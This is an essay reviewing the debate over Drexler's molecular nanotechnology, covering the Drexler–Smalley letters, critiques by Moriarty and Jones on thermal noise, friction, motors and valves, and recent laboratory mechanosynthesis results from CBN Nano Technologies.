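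Drexler's doubling time is calculated by dividing a number of atoms by a speed. In *Nick Szabo's Papers and Concise Tutorials*, Szabo relays Tim May's objection that counting atoms and operations is very different from designing a machine that gets correctly through perhaps trillions of physical states between the raw material and a finished copy. Szabo compares the task to designing a metabolism that turns food into another bacterium. The objection seems right. The doubling time follows from Drexler's assumptions, but they include a working method for making every part.

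Exponential manufacturing also alarmed people because a replicator that escaped and found raw materials outdoors might go on copying itself. Drexler named this scenario "gray goo," a name he now regrets. One precaution was to keep the instructions out of the replicators. Kurzweil writes in *The Drexler-Smalley debate on molecular assembly* that Drexler and Merkle proposed broadcasting the instructions from a single store to trillions of assemblers, so that copying would stop when the broadcast stopped.

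The nanofactory, a more thorough answer, would be a desktop box of machines fixed in place, each doing one small job and none able to copy itself. Drexler had worked out the system by 1992, and by 2003 he was telling critics that it contained no roaming, replicating robots. But somebody still has to make the machines inside. Chris Phoenix, a supporter of the scheme, told Semiconductor Digest for *Making sense of the molecular machine shop* that the only way to build a nanofactory is with another nanofactory. Nanofactories can also multiply as explosively as replicators. Drexler thought that a one-kilogram factory able to make all its own parts could copy itself in about an hour, and that thirty doublings would produce a million tons of factories in little more than a day. The nanofactory makes accidents less likely, but it needs the same chemistry as the replicator.

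### Fat fingers and sticky fingers

Richard Smalley won the 1996 Nobel Prize in Chemistry for the discovery of fullerenes, which are cage-shaped carbon molecules, and was a leading advocate of nanotechnology research. In *Of Chemistry, Love and Nanobots*, a short article for Scientific American, Smalley (2001) asked how soon Drexler's robots would arrive and answered "never". He gave two reasons, both of which he had mentioned in a 1997 Los Angeles Times article, *Scientists Pursue an Atomic Bricklayer*.

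Smalley called his first objection the fat fingers problem. Finney's *Re: SciAm* (2001), a mailing list post, excerpts Smalley's argument. The strength of a chemical bond depends on all the atoms nearby, so he argues that a robot would need a separate manipulator for each of those atoms to control a reaction. The manipulators would not fit, because they are themselves made of atoms and the reaction takes place in a region about one nanometer across. The arm Drexler designed is 30 nanometers thick.

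Smalley's fat fingers argument fails as a proof of impossibility, partly because he was criticizing a scheme that Drexler had not proposed. In Drexler's scheme, a single tool holds a reactive molecule, and the other atoms stay in place because they are bonded to their neighbors. Freitas and Merkle add that many reactions involve only two reactants, so one can sit on a surface while a single probe tip brings the other, as experimenters had already shown with scanning tunneling microscopes.

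A weaker version of the objection still applies, because even a single tool takes up room. Nottingham physicist Philip Moriarty raised this point under Jones's Soft Machines post *Is mechanosynthesis feasible?*, from the winter of 2004–05. He asked whether, in one reaction drawn in *Nanosystems*, the tools or their mounts would get in each other's way, a problem chemists call steric hindrance. It may rule out some reactions without affecting others.

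Smalley's second reason was the sticky fingers problem. The atoms of the manipulator would bond to the atom it was carrying, so the manipulator would often be unable to release it in the right place. This objection fits Drexler's design much better than the first, because his tools hold their cargo by chemical bonds. The twist and pull in Drexler's drawing is a solution on paper for one reaction, and other reactions would need their own. But Smalley wrote only that release would "often" be impossible, which does not establish that it always would be.

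Freitas and Merkle point out that one workable design would prove feasibility, whereas a proof of impossibility has to exclude every possible design. Smalley had not come close to doing that. They offer the ribosome as a counterexample, since it puts amino acids together in a programmed order without running into Smalley's "fat fingers" or "sticky fingers" problems. The ribosome does show that a molecular machine can assemble things by positioning their parts, but it makes a flexible chain that folds up by itself in water, which is very different from placing carbon atoms on a diamond in a vacuum. Works in Progress, though sympathetic to Drexler, adds a warning about proofs of concept. Birds proved that heavier-than-air flight was possible, but machines that flap their wings turned out to be much less capable than airplanes.

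Freitas and Merkle were less careful when they predicted dates. The first manually operated mechanical replicator dated from 1957 and the first automatic one from 2002, 45 years later. Researchers had assembled a living amoeba from the parts of other amoebas in 1970 and again in 1974. Freitas and Merkle added 45 years to those dates and suggested that the first assembler or nanofactory might arrive between 2015 and 2019, but neither arrived in that period.

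### The letters of 2003

In 2003 Drexler published an open letter to Smalley on the Foresight Institute's website. That December, Chemical & Engineering News printed it with Smalley's reply, a second letter from Drexler, and Smalley's conclusion.

In the open letter, Drexler accused Smalley of attacking a straw man. He wrote that assemblers, like enzymes and ribosomes, "neither have nor need these 'Smalley fingers'". He said he had always proposed positioning reactive molecules, not manipulating individual atoms. He asked Smalley to support an independent scientific review and closed by quoting Smalley's remark that scientists who call something impossible are probably wrong.

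The complaint is fair when applied to *Nanosystems* but less so to *Engines of Creation*, the book that made Drexler famous. Moriarty quotes its claim that assemblers will "place atoms in almost any reasonable arrangement". Smalley read the book in 1991 and, in his reply, credited it with starting his own work in nanotechnology.

Smalley began his reply by apologizing for any misrepresentation. He then interpreted Drexler as conceding that fingers cannot place single atoms, and argued that larger building blocks would need even more fingers because they contain more atoms to control. This argument is the weakest part of the letter because it ignores the bonds that already hold a molecule together.

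Smalley's argument about enzymes was better. He agreed that an assembler using something like an enzyme could do precise chemistry, but asked where the robot would get the enzymes and how it would replace them when they wore out. Enzymes and ribosomes work only in water, he wrote, so they cannot make anything that is unstable in water. Living things do not make silicon crystals, steel, copper, aluminum or titanium. If Drexler had in mind an enzyme-like chemistry that works without water, Smalley wanted to hear about it, because it would be a vast area of chemistry that had "eluded us for centuries".

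Smalley overstated enzymes' need for water. Aleksey Zaks and Alexander Klibanov reported in 1984 that a digestive enzyme from pigs stays active in almost dry organic solvents, even at 100 °C. Natural enzymes still do not make silicon chips, though. The bigger problem with Smalley's objection is that Drexler never planned to put enzymes in the finished machine. He had mentioned them only as examples of molecules that do precise chemistry without fingers.

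In his second letter, Drexler wrote that nanofactories contain "no enzymes, no living cells". They use computers, conveyors and positioning devices, and, in his account, chemical groups fixed next to the reaction site can do the work of a solvent or a catalyst. The machine prevents most side reactions by keeping molecules apart until they are supposed to react. If a reaction still gives the wrong product, the designer must change the conditions or choose a different target.

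Drexler also proposed that engineers would first use self-assembly in solution to make molecular machines, use these to gain some control over position, and then build more capable machines. *Nanosystems* describes the same kind of path, with early machines that work in liquid and later ones that make diamondoid parts in an inert chamber. Smalley's point about water applies to this path because, at some stage, machines that work in liquid, or their successors, have to produce the first parts for machines that work dry. Drexler did not say in the letter which reactions would do that.

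In his last letter, Smalley complained that Drexler had stopped talking about real chemistry. He wrote that pushing two molecules together will cause a reaction, but usually the wrong one. To get the right one, the atoms have to follow a particular path through a space of many dimensions, and a robot arm controls only a few of those dimensions. He thought the reactions that would work reliably would make "a very, very short list". He argued much less well in the rest of the letter, where he treated Drexler's failure to supply a working strategy as silent agreement that the idea could not work, and accused Drexler and his circle of scaring children with stories about runaway robots.

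Smalley's objection that still matters is that only a short list of reactions would work. Controlling the position of molecules, as Drexler proposed, prevents unwanted reactions by keeping molecules apart, but it does not ensure that two molecules pressed together will react in the right way. Molecules that do not would have to be excluded, and neither man estimated how many reactions would be left. Drexler said that *Nanosystems* had survived a decade of scientific scrutiny, but Jones noted that most scientists had found it too short on practical detail to be worth criticizing. An independent review by the US National Research Council concluded in 2006 that nobody could yet reliably predict the range of reactions, error rates or speed of such systems.

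### Moriarty and the missing machine language

Moriarty moved single molecules in his own laboratory, and he was willing to argue about particular reactions. Moriarty (2005), an introduction in *Nanotechnology* to a public debate at Nottingham, calls the core idea, computer-controlled chemistry on single atoms and molecules, "inspiring yet demonstrably valid". But he objects that *Nanosystems* leaves out the "low-level machine language". In a computer, this is the set of basic instructions that the processor carries out, and no program can run without it. In a nanofactory, the equivalent would be the detailed chemistry of each step for each material. Drexler had drawn gears, arms and conveyors in detail, but nobody had yet carried out even the simplest reaction in the book, the mechanical removal of one hydrogen atom.

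Moriarty said he would gladly attempt the experiment himself if Drexler's work contained a coherent strategy for the lowest-level steps. He therefore welcomed a plan by Robert Freitas for making the first diamond-building tool. Freitas wanted to grow an upside-down pyramid of crystalline diamond on top of the tool molecule to serve as a handle. Moriarty replied that other researchers had grown diamond from seed molecules but never in this shape, and he thought Freitas's pyramid probably would not grow either. Freitas's second option was to press a broken probe tip onto the molecule and let bonds form at random, but he admitted that this would give poor control over the tool's position and stiffness. Soft Machines published 56 pages of letters in which Moriarty and Phoenix argued over such details.

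Hal Finney, commenting on the blog, objected that these criticisms applied to Freitas and not to Drexler, who believed such experiments were still too far off. Moriarty answered that Freitas had based his plan on the diamond chemistry in *Nanosystems*, and that Drexler had listed such work with probe tips as a possible first stage. When Moriarty asked Drexler about the reaction with the crowded tools, Drexler said there was nothing fundamental about it and he would choose another.

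That is a normal thing for an engineer to say about a single part, but it becomes a problem when the claim is that assemblers can make almost anything. Jones argued that every system researchers try and have to discard takes them further from a universal machine. A programmable arm may be able to reach any point, but the materials determine which bonds form there. Knowing which reactions build diamond helps very little with building copper or a cell membrane. Moriarty expected workable recipes only for a narrow set of well-chosen materials, and he called the claim that such machines could make virtually anything "fundamentally flawed".

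Drexler told Moriarty that the "universal assembler" was another straw man that distorted his 1986 proposal. Moriarty found this remarkable, since "Universal Assemblers" is a heading in *Engines of Creation*, and under it Drexler wrote that assemblers would let people build "almost anything that the laws of nature allow to exist". Drexler's supporters have since made more modest claims. *Nanofactory*, a web page that promotes the scheme, describes a machine that turns simple hydrocarbons such as natural gas into a range of diamondoid products. If it worked, it might make excellent computers and very strong structural parts, but it would not make a pancreas, and it would fall well short of the general-purpose device in Kurzweil's forecast.

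## Why machines behave differently at the scale of molecules

Moriarty asked which reactions would make the parts of a nanofactory. Jones, who studies soft materials such as polymers, doubts that the parts would run properly even if somebody made them. Drexler wrote in the preface to *Nanosystems* that molecular manufacturing "applies the principles of mechanical engineering to chemistry". Jones thinks those principles suit car engines but not machines the size of a virus, because heat, surfaces and liquids matter far more at that scale.

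In *The future of nanotechnology*, an article for Physics World (2004), Jones wrote that he did not think Drexler's approach contradicts any physical law, but that it is the least likely route to advanced nanotechnology. IEEE Spectrum overstated his position on the contents page of its 2008 singularity report, which said that tiny repair robots "violate the laws of physics". Jones never wrote that, as the Foresight Institute's *Which way(s) to advanced nanotechnology?* points out.

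### Shaking, sticking and thick water

In a liquid, molecules constantly hit a small object from all sides. The impacts do not quite cancel, so the object jitters, which is called Brownian motion. A vacuum removes these impacts, but the object's own atoms keep vibrating, so its parts still bend and stretch at random.

Surfaces matter more in small machines because shrinking a machine a thousandfold in every direction makes its surface a thousand times larger relative to its volume. The van der Waals force, which pulls nearby molecules together, has no noticeable effect on a door hinge but can lock a tiny one. Engineers who make microscopic machines from silicon call this problem stiction, and it ruins many of their devices.

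Water also behaves differently. The Reynolds number (size times speed times density, divided by viscosity) measures an object's inertia relative to the drag of the liquid. It is about a million for a person swimming and about 0.00001 for a submarine one micrometer long moving at ten micrometers a second. If the submarine's engine stopped, it would coast less than a thousandth of a nanometer, a small fraction of the width of an atom.

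The point about viscosity applies to the robots that Kurzweil expects to send through the bloodstream, but not inside Drexler's sealed chamber, which contains no liquid. Jones illustrated his article with an artist's picture of such a robot clearing a blocked vein. In a letter that Jones reprinted in *The future of nanotechnology; Drexler and Jones exchange letters*, Drexler objected that the picture was not based on his work and that three chapters of *Nanosystems* analyze thermal motion, surface forces and friction in depth. Jones conceded that no reader of *Nanosystems* could think Drexler was unaware of these problems. They disagree about whether designers can get around them.

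### How far a part wobbles

Suppose a spring of stiffness k holds a part in place. Moving the part a distance x stores energy ½kx² in the spring. At temperature T, heat supplies an average of ½k<sub>B</sub>T of this energy, where k<sub>B</sub> is Boltzmann's constant. Setting the two equal gives the root-mean-square displacement, a measure of how far the part typically strays:

x<sub>rms</sub> = √(k<sub>B</sub>T/k)

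At room temperature (300 K), the thermal energy k<sub>B</sub>T is about 4.1 × 10<sup>−21</sup> joules. A part held with a stiffness of 10 newtons per meter therefore strays by about 0.02 nanometers, roughly an eighth of the 0.154-nanometer bond between two carbon atoms in diamond. A soft, protein-like part with an illustrative stiffness of 0.1 newtons per meter would stray by 0.2 nanometers, more than the length of that bond.

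The table also gives the chance that the part is more than 0.1 nanometers off target in one direction, assuming the displacements follow a bell curve.

| Stiffness (N/m) | Typical displacement (nm) | Share of a carbon–carbon bond | Chance of being more than 0.1 nm off |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.02 | 13% | about one in a million |
| 1 | 0.064 | 42% | 12% |
| 0.1 | 0.2 | 132% | 62% |

A solid diamond rod as long and thick as Drexler's assembler arm would have a sideways stiffness of about 120 newtons per meter. The arm's hollow center and joints would make it softer, so 10 newtons per meter is a cautious figure. Cooling the arm from room temperature to the temperature of liquid nitrogen would only halve its thermal wobble.

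On the same bell curve, meeting Drexler's target of one error in 10<sup>15</sup> would require chemistry that still works when the tool is off target by about eight times the typical displacement. For an arm with a stiffness of 10 newtons per meter, that is 0.16 nanometers, a full bond length.

Jones accepts the calculation in *Nanosystems* that the tip of an arm can stay within the diameter of an atom. He calls this necessary but doubts that it is sufficient, because a machine has many parts, each fastened to others that are also shaking. Ten springs of 10 newtons per meter joined end to end have a combined stiffness of only 1 newton per meter. As the table shows, this raises the chance of being 0.1 nanometers off from one in a million to about one in eight. A designer can make the supports thicker or the chain shorter, but somebody has to do this for a whole machine and show that it still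 works.

### Six challenges and a list of unsolved problems

In a blog post from around Christmas 2005, *Six challenges for molecular nanotechnology*, Jones set out what he wanted the technology's supporters to show. He said it was what he would write if he had to referee a $50 million proposal to develop the technology. He would reject it but suggest $2 million for preliminary studies and ask the applicants to come back in two years.

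Freitas and Merkle had been compiling their own list of technical challenges since 2001, and they added the points raised by Jones and Moriarty. They published it as the Nanofactory Collaboration's *Remaining Technical Challenges for Achieving Positional Diamondoid Molecular Manufacturing and Diamondoid Nanofactories*. The list has dozens of items, but they call it "almost certainly incomplete", and they were still editing the page in September 2024. On most of Jones's points, they agree that the work remains to be done.

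### Parts that keep their shape

Jones's first challenge concerns surfaces. Atoms at the edge of a crystal lack some of their neighbors, so they often shift and bond in a new pattern, which surface scientists call reconstruction. Designers of nanofactory gears and bearings used software that treats a structure as stable if every atom has the right number of bonds and no bond is badly distorted. Jones thought this test was unreliable for parts that are mostly surface and full of strained bonds. He cited evidence that some small diamond clusters develop a coating of graphite-like carbon.

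A part does not need to be in its most stable form. Diamond is less stable than graphite at ordinary pressure, but an energy barrier keeps it from turning into graphite. Jones asked for quantum-chemical calculations of the stability of particular machine parts, followed by simulations of how long the less stable ones would last.

The usual reply is that covering the surface with hydrogen gives the outer carbon atoms something to bond to. A commenter in *The hard limits of hard nanotech*, a LessWrong forum discussion of Jones's 2008 article, mentioned adamantane, a ten-carbon piece of the diamond lattice capped with hydrogen. It melts at 270 °C and crystallizes again without turning into graphite. *Stability of Nanodiamond* likewise describes surface hydrogen as fundamental to whether nanodiamonds are stable.

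Later calculations support the reply for simple shapes. Tarasov, Izotova and colleagues (2011), with Freitas as a coauthor, studied particles up to two nanometers across in *Structural stability of clean, passivated, and partially dehydrogenated cuboid and octahedral nanodiamonds*. In further simulations, fully hydrogenated particles of one to two nanometers stayed stable even with ledges and corners. But a two-nanometer cube of diamond has about 1,400 atoms, while Freitas and Merkle expect gears and bearings to have up to 10,000 and often to be curved and strained. Mechanosynthesis also has to strip hydrogen off a surface before it can add carbon, so half-built parts must stay stable with some of their hydrogen missing.

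Jones's second challenge concerns thermal noise. He asked for simulations of a reasonably complex machine at a realistic temperature, with both the mechanism and its mounting free to shake. Simulations made with Nanorex's software already showed parts wobbling, but they held the structures still at fixed points. A supporter named Jim promised in the comments to design a diamondoid clock and see whether its hands stayed synchronized.

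Freitas and Merkle had examined how the walls of an assembler would bow under pressure, thermal noise and collisions. Others in the LessWrong discussion noted that scanning probe microscopes have positioned tips with atomic precision at room temperature for decades. That is good evidence about a tip, but Jones had already granted that point. A laboratory microscope's tip is also mounted on a large solid instrument that hardly shakes, an advantage that a nanofactory lacks. In their list, Freitas and Merkle accept Jones's reasoning almost word for word and ask for the same simulations.

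### Friction and heat

Jones's third challenge is friction. He agreed that clean diamond surfaces should slide with very little friction by ordinary standards. But he wrote that the friction estimates in *Nanosystems* are much too low where they can be checked against molecular simulations, such as one Harrison and colleagues published in 1992. A nanofactory would have an enormous area of sliding surface in a small space, so even slight friction might heat it badly.

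At the scale of molecules, friction occurs when some of the energy a motor puts into an orderly motion, such as the turning of a shaft, escapes into the random vibrations that make up heat. This happens whenever bonds stretch so far that the force is no longer proportional to the stretch. Jones asked supporters of molecular machines to apply the many recent findings about nanoscale friction to their designs, and then to simulate simple driven machines.

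The heat would also make his first challenge harder. The standard estimate assumes that atoms have 10<sup>13</sup> chances a second to cross an energy barrier. On that assumption, a barrier of 1.5 electronvolts, less than half the strength of a carbon–carbon bond, would protect a part for about 50,000 years at 300 K but only nine days at 400 K.

Supporters offered more in response to this challenge than to any other. Freitas and Merkle trace the problem to the physicist Richard Feynman, who suggested in 1959 running tiny bearings without lubricant, and to Drexler's 1987 analysis of how the symmetry of two surfaces affects friction between them. They also cite simulations by groups at NASA and Caltech, in which molecular gears and pumps worked well above their design speeds, and an experiment by John Cumings and Alex Zettl in which nested carbon nanotubes slid almost without friction. The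 experiment shows that moving parts don't always stick at this scale.

The most useful later study is *Evaluating the Friction of Rotary Joints in Molecular Machines* (Hogg, Moses and Allis, 2017), which compares nested nanotubes with a diamond rotor held at each end by a single chemical bond that acts as an axle. Good bearings are hard to simulate because they take so long to slow down. However, the random kicks that make a rotor jitter also slow it when it spins, and the two effects are linked by σ² = 2k<sub>B</sub>TJγ, where σ is the strength of the kicks, J the rotor's moment of inertia and γ the rate at which it slows. Hogg and colleagues could therefore measure the jitter over five nanoseconds and calculate that the rotor would take about 70 nanoseconds to lose most of its spin.

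At the same speed, the bonded rotor lost 1/120 as much energy as the nanotubes. At 16 billion turns a second, it lost about 1.5 × 10<sup>−23</sup> joules to friction per turn, less than one percent of k<sub>B</sub>T. A cubic centimeter filled with such rotors, all spinning at that speed, would still give off more than a megawatt of heat. Frictional heating falls with the square of the speed, so at a million turns a second, the speed at which Drexler's arm was supposed to work, the same cubic centimeter would produce about five milliwatts. Jones is therefore right to worry about heat in machines that run as fast as they can, but friction in bearings like this one would not stop a slower factory.

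The simulation is also relevant to thermal noise, because it modeled 10,345 atoms, including a diamond housing. The rotor kept its shape well, with its moment of inertia varying by less than one percent. But the simulation had only one moving part and held some atoms in fixed positions, and nobody can yet make the molecule.

### The motor and the airlock

The motor in *Nanosystems* works like a Van de Graaff generator in reverse. The generator uses a moving belt to carry charge and build up a voltage, whereas the motor would use a voltage to move charge and turn a rotor. Jones called the design ingenious but incomplete, because it needs two materials that hold their electrons with different strengths and Drexler had not said which. Metals would be an obvious choice, but their surfaces might rearrange or stick.

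The electrons would tunnel across a small gap, because a solid contact could stick. Tunneling current typically changes about tenfold when the gap changes by 0.1 nanometers, so a wobble of 0.02 nanometers would change it by more than half. Jones asked for a design that specifies every atom and for tests of that design. Freitas and Merkle ask for the same in their list, and suggest replacing metal with doped diamond or forms of graphene. Brian Wang, another supporter, proposed in the comments on Jones's post that lasers could power early machines until someone built a motor.

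The fifth challenge is the chamber's seal. A nanofactory must take in raw material while keeping out water and oxygen. Jones noted that anyone who has worked with vacuum equipment knows the trouble comes from the openings. *Nanosystems* roughly sketches a device to let in chosen molecules, and supporters cite the pumps in cell membranes as evidence that it could work. But those pumps must be flexible to work, and they make mistakes that a cell can tolerate. Jones asked for a molecular design, in rigid materials, of a valve that admits one kind of molecule and excludes water and oxygen "with 100% efficiency".

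Perfect purity is too much to ask, and Jones came close to saying so. When a commenter suggested perfect filtering by osmosis, he replied that thermodynamics forbids it. Each tenfold gain in purity adds the same amount to the work needed to keep a contaminant out, so perfect purity would take infinite work. Freitas and Merkle ask for "nearly 100%" in their version.

The rate at which a valve lets through the wrong molecules matters a great deal. One reader proposed "six sigma", which in industry usually means 3.4 errors per million. A factory making a kilogram of diamond an hour from acetylene would take in about 2.5 × 10<sup>25</sup> molecules an hour. At that error rate, each of its 14 million billion arms would meet some 6,000 stray molecules an hour. A second valve of the same quality behind the first would reduce this to one stray an hour for every fifty arms, if the two made their errors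 independently. Putting valves in series therefore looks like a solution on paper, but someone would still have to design the valve.

Jones also expects proteins to stick to the diamond surfaces of machines inside the body, as they do to most other surfaces, clogging the valves and provoking the immune system. In the comments on Soft Machines, a reader named Hal noted that Freitas had considered polymer coatings and mechanical scrapers for his respirocyte, a proposed artificial red blood cell. Hal suggested giving a hard device a soft outer layer. This is sensible, but it would make the outside of the machine much more like the biological devices Jones prefers.

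### A path from here to there

Finally, Jones asked for a credible way to get from present technology to the first nanofactory. Freitas plans to build diamond directly with scanning probe microscopes. He and Merkle say they most urgently need a positioning system accurate to between 0.02 and 0.05 nanometers over round trips of a micrometer. Jones urged them to work with the people who run such microscopes. He agreed with Drexler that soft machines in water were the place to start, but he could not see how anyone would get from those to hard, dry ones, since the two work in "completely incompatible environments", and he asked for a concrete plan.

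Jones joined the working group for a roadmap that the Foresight Institute and the research organization Battelle published in 2007, which listed what needed doing but gave little detail on how to do it. In an interview quoted in the Foresight Institute's *What kind of nanomachines will advanced nanotechnology use?*, Jones said there had been some progress on his first three challenges until about 2008 and none that he knew of on the motor or the valve. James Lewis, writing for the institute, agreed that the issues "remain largely unanswered" and that nobody had published a detailed path. Jones's date is a little early, since the nanodiamond calculations came in 2011 and the rotor study later still, though both dealt with single parts.

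Wang argued that scientists avoided the field because it was bad for their careers, and that the early work could not advance without funding. Jones replied by pointing to DNA nanotechnology, which uses the pairing rules of DNA to make strands fold into chosen shapes. Its researchers also complained about funding and had no early products to sell, yet other scientists saw the first results and joined in, and Jones had just sifted through more than 500 papers on it. Wang answered that DNA researchers had inherited tools from the billions spent on sequencing the human genome. This is a fair point, but it also means that their route was easier.

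Hal thought Jones sometimes went too far in concluding that the machines probably would not work, since nobody knew yet. Jones agreed that there was no proof that they wouldn't work, but said they looked less likely to work the longer supporters went without significant progress. He quoted the physicist Laurence Eaves, who had said "I don't see any show-starters" at the Nottingham debate.

### Machines that use the shaking

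Jones proposes copying the way cells work instead. A cell's motors, pumps and factories run in warm water under constant bombardment by molecules, and they depend on conditions that would disrupt a tiny gearbox. *Challenges in Soft Nanotechnology* (Jones, 2009) describes the main design principles, including self-assembly, in which Brownian motion brings molecules together in many arrangements and weak attractions hold the right one in place. The molecules' own properties determine that arrangement, so no mechanical arm has to position them.

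In a biological motor, thermal motion pushes a flexible molecule back and forth, while a chemical reaction changes its shape at the right moments so that steps in one direction become more likely than steps back. The motor needs the reaction's energy because random heat alone cannot drive it in one direction. Chemists have built simple motors of this kind from DNA and from interlocked ring molecules.

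Soft machines have problems too. Researchers have made small particles that propel themselves with a chemical reaction on one side, but Brownian motion keeps turning them. A particle one micrometer wide holds its direction for about a second. A particle a tenth as wide holds its direction for less than a thousandth of a second, because the time is proportional to the cube of the width. In 2009, Jones wrote that chemical sensing and information processing had only just begun, and that self-replication was out of reach for any synthetic system.

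Jones expects the most from this approach in medicine, since a cell's basic operations take place at the same scale. *The slow road to digital matter*, which he wrote twenty years after Kurzweil's 2005 book, gives the example of the Covid vaccines from Moderna and BioNTech, whose self-assembled particles carry messenger RNA into cells. These are real products, but they are a long way from robots that repair the body cell by cell or read out the contents of a brain.

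According to GiveWell's *A conversation with Richard Jones on September 30, 2014* (2014), notes made for a study of nanotechnology's risks, Jones doubted that any advanced nanotechnology, including soft machines, could make most of the structures physics allows. He also thought it unlikely to outperform living things at their own tasks. He could not see how to get from soft machines to hard ones but could not rule it out on technical grounds.

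Drexler's best answer is that evolution has explored only a small part of what is possible. In his letter to Physics World, he wrote that a jet aircraft is very unlike a bird and a telescope is very unlike an eye. Jones accepts that cells are optimized only for warm, wet conditions, and he does not exclude the possibility that Drexler's machines would work in a hard vacuum at 3 K. In 2008, however, he wrote that the economic importance of machines limited to a cold vacuum would be "virtually nil". He was mistaken, because chip factories do much of their work in vacuum chambers and their products work well in ordinary conditions. A nanofactory that worked only in a cold vacuum could still be very valuable if its products worked outside it.

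Some people in Silicon Valley expect superhuman AI to develop molecular nanotechnology quickly, whatever has delayed it so far. Jones thinks that might be plausible if politics had caused the delay, but he doubts AI will help if the designs rest on the wrong lessons from biology. AI could do much of what he asked for in 2005, since his first five challenges are mostly calculations and designs. The calculations might show that the parts fall apart. Even if the results were good, somebody would still have to do the laboratory chemistry that the sixth challenge requires.

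## What laboratory mechanosynthesis has shown

When Drexler and Smalley exchanged letters in 2003, nobody had built anything by the method they were arguing about. In December 2025, CBN Nano Technologies, an Ottawa company, published the first in a series of experimental papers on mechanosynthesis. Its researchers press single molecules against a silicon surface, and the molecules either pull atoms off the surface or leave carbon atoms on it. Freitas and Merkle are among the coauthors. The largest carbon pattern so far contains only 18 atoms, but the papers include trial counts, which provide data on parts of the 2003 argument.

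### From xenon atoms to Moriarty's project

In 1989 Don Eigler and Erhard Schweizer of IBM used an STM to spell the company's name with 35 xenon atoms on a nickel crystal. Xenon sticks to nickel so weakly that the tip could drag the atoms without breaking a chemical bond. By 1995 researchers could also remove single hydrogen atoms from silicon by firing electrons at them from the tip. In 2003 Noriaki Oyabu and colleagues in Osaka pressed a tip gently into silicon and pulled out a chosen atom by mechanical force alone. They also put an atom back into an empty site.

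Experimenters therefore had some mechanical control over strongly bonded atoms before the Drexler–Smalley letters appeared. But they seldom knew which atoms were at the end of the tip, which made reactions hard to repeat and harder to design in advance. In his 2005 introduction to the Nottingham debate, Moriarty pointed out that nobody had yet removed a hydrogen atom mechanically. He also wrote that no experimental program to develop such reactions existed and that one would be a laudable goal. Some enthusiasts were claiming at the time that a crash program could produce a working molecular manufacturing system in less than a decade.

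In a 2006 review requested by the US Congress, a National Research Council committee found that the performance of molecular manufacturing systems was too hard to predict and that nobody could say which line of research would lead to them. The committee did not call the idea impossible, and it recommended funding researchers who could produce experimental demonstrations and connect them to the theory.

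According to the Foresight Institute's *Diamond mechanosynthesis for atomically precise nanotechnology to be explored experimentally*, a British research council gave Moriarty £1.53 million over five years, starting in October 2008, to find out whether a scanning probe could build diamond atom by atom. He set out to test proposals by Freitas and Merkle.

The Foresight Institute's *Mechanical manipulation of silicon dimers on a silicon surface* reports that Moriarty's group got its results on silicon, which he found much easier to work with than diamond. Atoms on a clean silicon surface form pairs called dimers, which tilt so that one atom sits higher than the other. In 2011 the group flipped dimers from one tilt to the other at about 5 K, with no voltage, using only the pull of the tip. Pushing did not work, and in hundreds of attempts on the regular surface, the group never flipped one dimer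 without also flipping a neighbor. The experiment demonstrated a mechanical switch made of two atoms, but all the atoms kept their places and no material passed between tip and surface.

*From London to Morse via Binnig, Quate, and Gerber* (Alonso Perez, Blunt and colleagues, 2026) reviews two decades of the group's work and reports no diamond mechanosynthesis. The group also tried and failed to move a hydrogen atom mechanically from a tip to a bare silicon atom. In 2017 two other groups, one at IBM in Zurich and one in Alberta, succeeded within months of each other. Both added a hydrogen atom, the reverse of the reaction that Moriarty said in 2005 had not been done. Taleana Huff, who led the Alberta paper, later joined CBN.

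By January 2015 Moriarty had a smaller goal, which was to build a single three-dimensional nanoparticle one atom at a time. He, Jarvis and colleagues set it out in *Mechanochemistry at the Single Bond Limit*, a grant proposal they put online for anyone to review. The group is still working on it. By lowering copper atoms one by one from a tip, it has made a compact triangle of three, a shape that experimenters cannot make by pushing the atoms together sideways. It also has tentative evidence of a fourth atom out of the plane. Usually, though, the tip deposits one atom properly and then drops a clump.

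### Swapping the tip and the surface

CBN's main invention removes the uncertainty about the tip. Barrera, Thanabalasingam and colleagues (2025), in *Inverted-Mode Scanning Tunneling Microscopy for Atomically Precise Fabrication*, reversed the usual arrangement. The moving probe is a blunt, flat-ended piece of silicon, and molecules standing upright on the surface below serve as the sharp tips.

To make the probe, the researchers etch a silicon pyramid about 0.2 millimeters tall and heat it to 1,200 °C for five minutes. The heat cleans and blunts the point, leaving a flat crystal terrace tens of nanometers across. They can clean the same probe this way at least a dozen times. (An earlier method, which shaped the silicon inside the microscope, took from a few hours to a month.) For the first experiments, they covered the terrace with hydrogen.

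Each molecule has an adamantane cage at its core, with germanium in place of one carbon. Three legs bond to the lower surface. Two carbon atoms and a protective iodine cap are at the top. Many molecules land in the wrong position, but the researchers can find the upright ones because they give clear images.

When the probe passes over an upright molecule, current flows between the top of the molecule and the nearest part of the probe, so the microscope images the probe's flat end. A single molecule can image an area up to 100 nanometers across. Moving to the next molecule is like changing the tip while keeping the same work in view.

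To remove a hydrogen atom, the researchers go through these steps:

1. They image the probe's flat end and choose an atom.
2. They raise the voltage to around 4 volts until the iodine comes off. This leaves a carbon atom with an unpaired electron, which bonds eagerly to hydrogen.
3. They line the molecule up with the target, set the voltage to zero, and switch off the feedback that normally controls the gap.
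4. They bring the two surfaces 0.2 nanometers closer, pull back and take another image. If nothing has changed, they go 0.05 nanometers deeper and try again.
5. Once the image changes, they inspect the site with a fresh molecule.

Moving the hydrogen from silicon to carbon releases about 2 electronvolts. But when the surfaces are too far apart, an energy barrier of about 1.2 electronvolts blocks the move, and at 4 K there is far too little heat for the atom to cross it. Bringing the surfaces together shrinks the barrier until it disappears. Mechanical motion thus replaces the heat used in ordinary chemistry, as Drexler had proposed.

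### Counting the trials

Barrera and colleagues removed a single hydrogen atom in 27 of 28 trials. Biostasis' *Mechanosynthesis*, a cryonics newsletter's favorable account of the work, repeats this figure as the success rate for hydrogen removal, but it overstates how accurately the researchers could aim. According to the paper's supplement, they removed the atom they had chosen in 20 trials and a different one in seven. In the last trial, the molecule broke, and the next approach went so deep that it stripped hydrogen from a large area. In 24 trials of removing a second atom beside the first, they removed a single atom every time and the intended one 21 times. At those rates, they would remove both intended atoms in five out of eight attempts.

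*Atomically precise mechanosynthesis of carbon structures on hydrogenated Si(100) by inverted-mode STM* (Cowie, Deimert and colleagues, 2026) describes the next step, adding material. The researchers first removed two hydrogen atoms with voltage pulses, leaving two reactive silicon atoms facing each other across a trough in the surface. They then pressed an uncapped molecule against this spot at zero voltage, and one of its carbon atoms bonded to the silicon. As they pulled back, the bond between carbon and germanium broke, and the two carbons stayed behind, forming a bridge across the trough.

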